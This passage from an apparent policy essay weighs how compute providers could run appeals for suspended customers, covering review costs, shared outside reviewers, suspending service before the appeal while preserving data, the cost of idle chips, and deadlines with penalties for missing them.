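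Reviewing appeals would cost more than sending letters, but providers might not receive many. The hypothetical provider with 100,000 customers flagged about 1,018 of them. At $200 per review, the total would be about $204,000 if everyone appealed and about $7,000 if 3.6% did, which was the appeal rate for Anthropic's bans in late 2025. A better appeal process would attract more appeals, and fraudsters could use AI to write thousands of them. Hungary's dispute body charges a nominal filing fee, and a refundable fee could discourage mass appeals without deterring real businesses.

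Small providers could also share an outside reviewer, as British banks share an ombudsman. This seems fairer than exempting them, because a startup that rents chips from a 30-person company depends on those chips as much as it would if it rented them from Amazon.

### Stopping a dangerous customer during an appeal

Giving some compute customers 90 days' notice would be reckless, because they could finish training a dangerous model before the notice expired. But a provider can stop the machines first and hear the appeal afterwards, as long as it keeps the customer's data.

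Storing data costs much less than running chips. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing 100 terabytes of saved models and training data would cost $2,000 a month, while the Singapore startup's 400 chips would cost $1,600 an hour at the price assumed earlier. In a dispute about payment or ownership, the provider could usually let the customer download its data at once. If the provider feared misuse of the model, it could keep the data but withhold it until the reviewer decided.

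Holding the chips for the customer is much more expensive. Leaving all 400 idle for ten days would cost about $384,000 in lost rent. The provider could rent them out on short contracts and promise the startup equivalent capacity if it won, but that promise becomes harder to keep as the weeks pass. Deadlines therefore have to be far shorter than Appeals Centre Europe's average of 65 days. Two business days for the provider's own answer would match Google's existing target, and an outside reviewer could plausibly settle a question about documents within another ten.

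Providers also need to face a consequence for missing a deadline. In a dispute about a name match or a share register, the law could require the provider to restore service automatically. Automatic restoration would be dangerous for a suspected attacker, since a backlog of paperwork could put the attacker back online. In those cases, the provider could instead owe the customer a fixed sum for each day it was late, if the customer turned out to be innocent.
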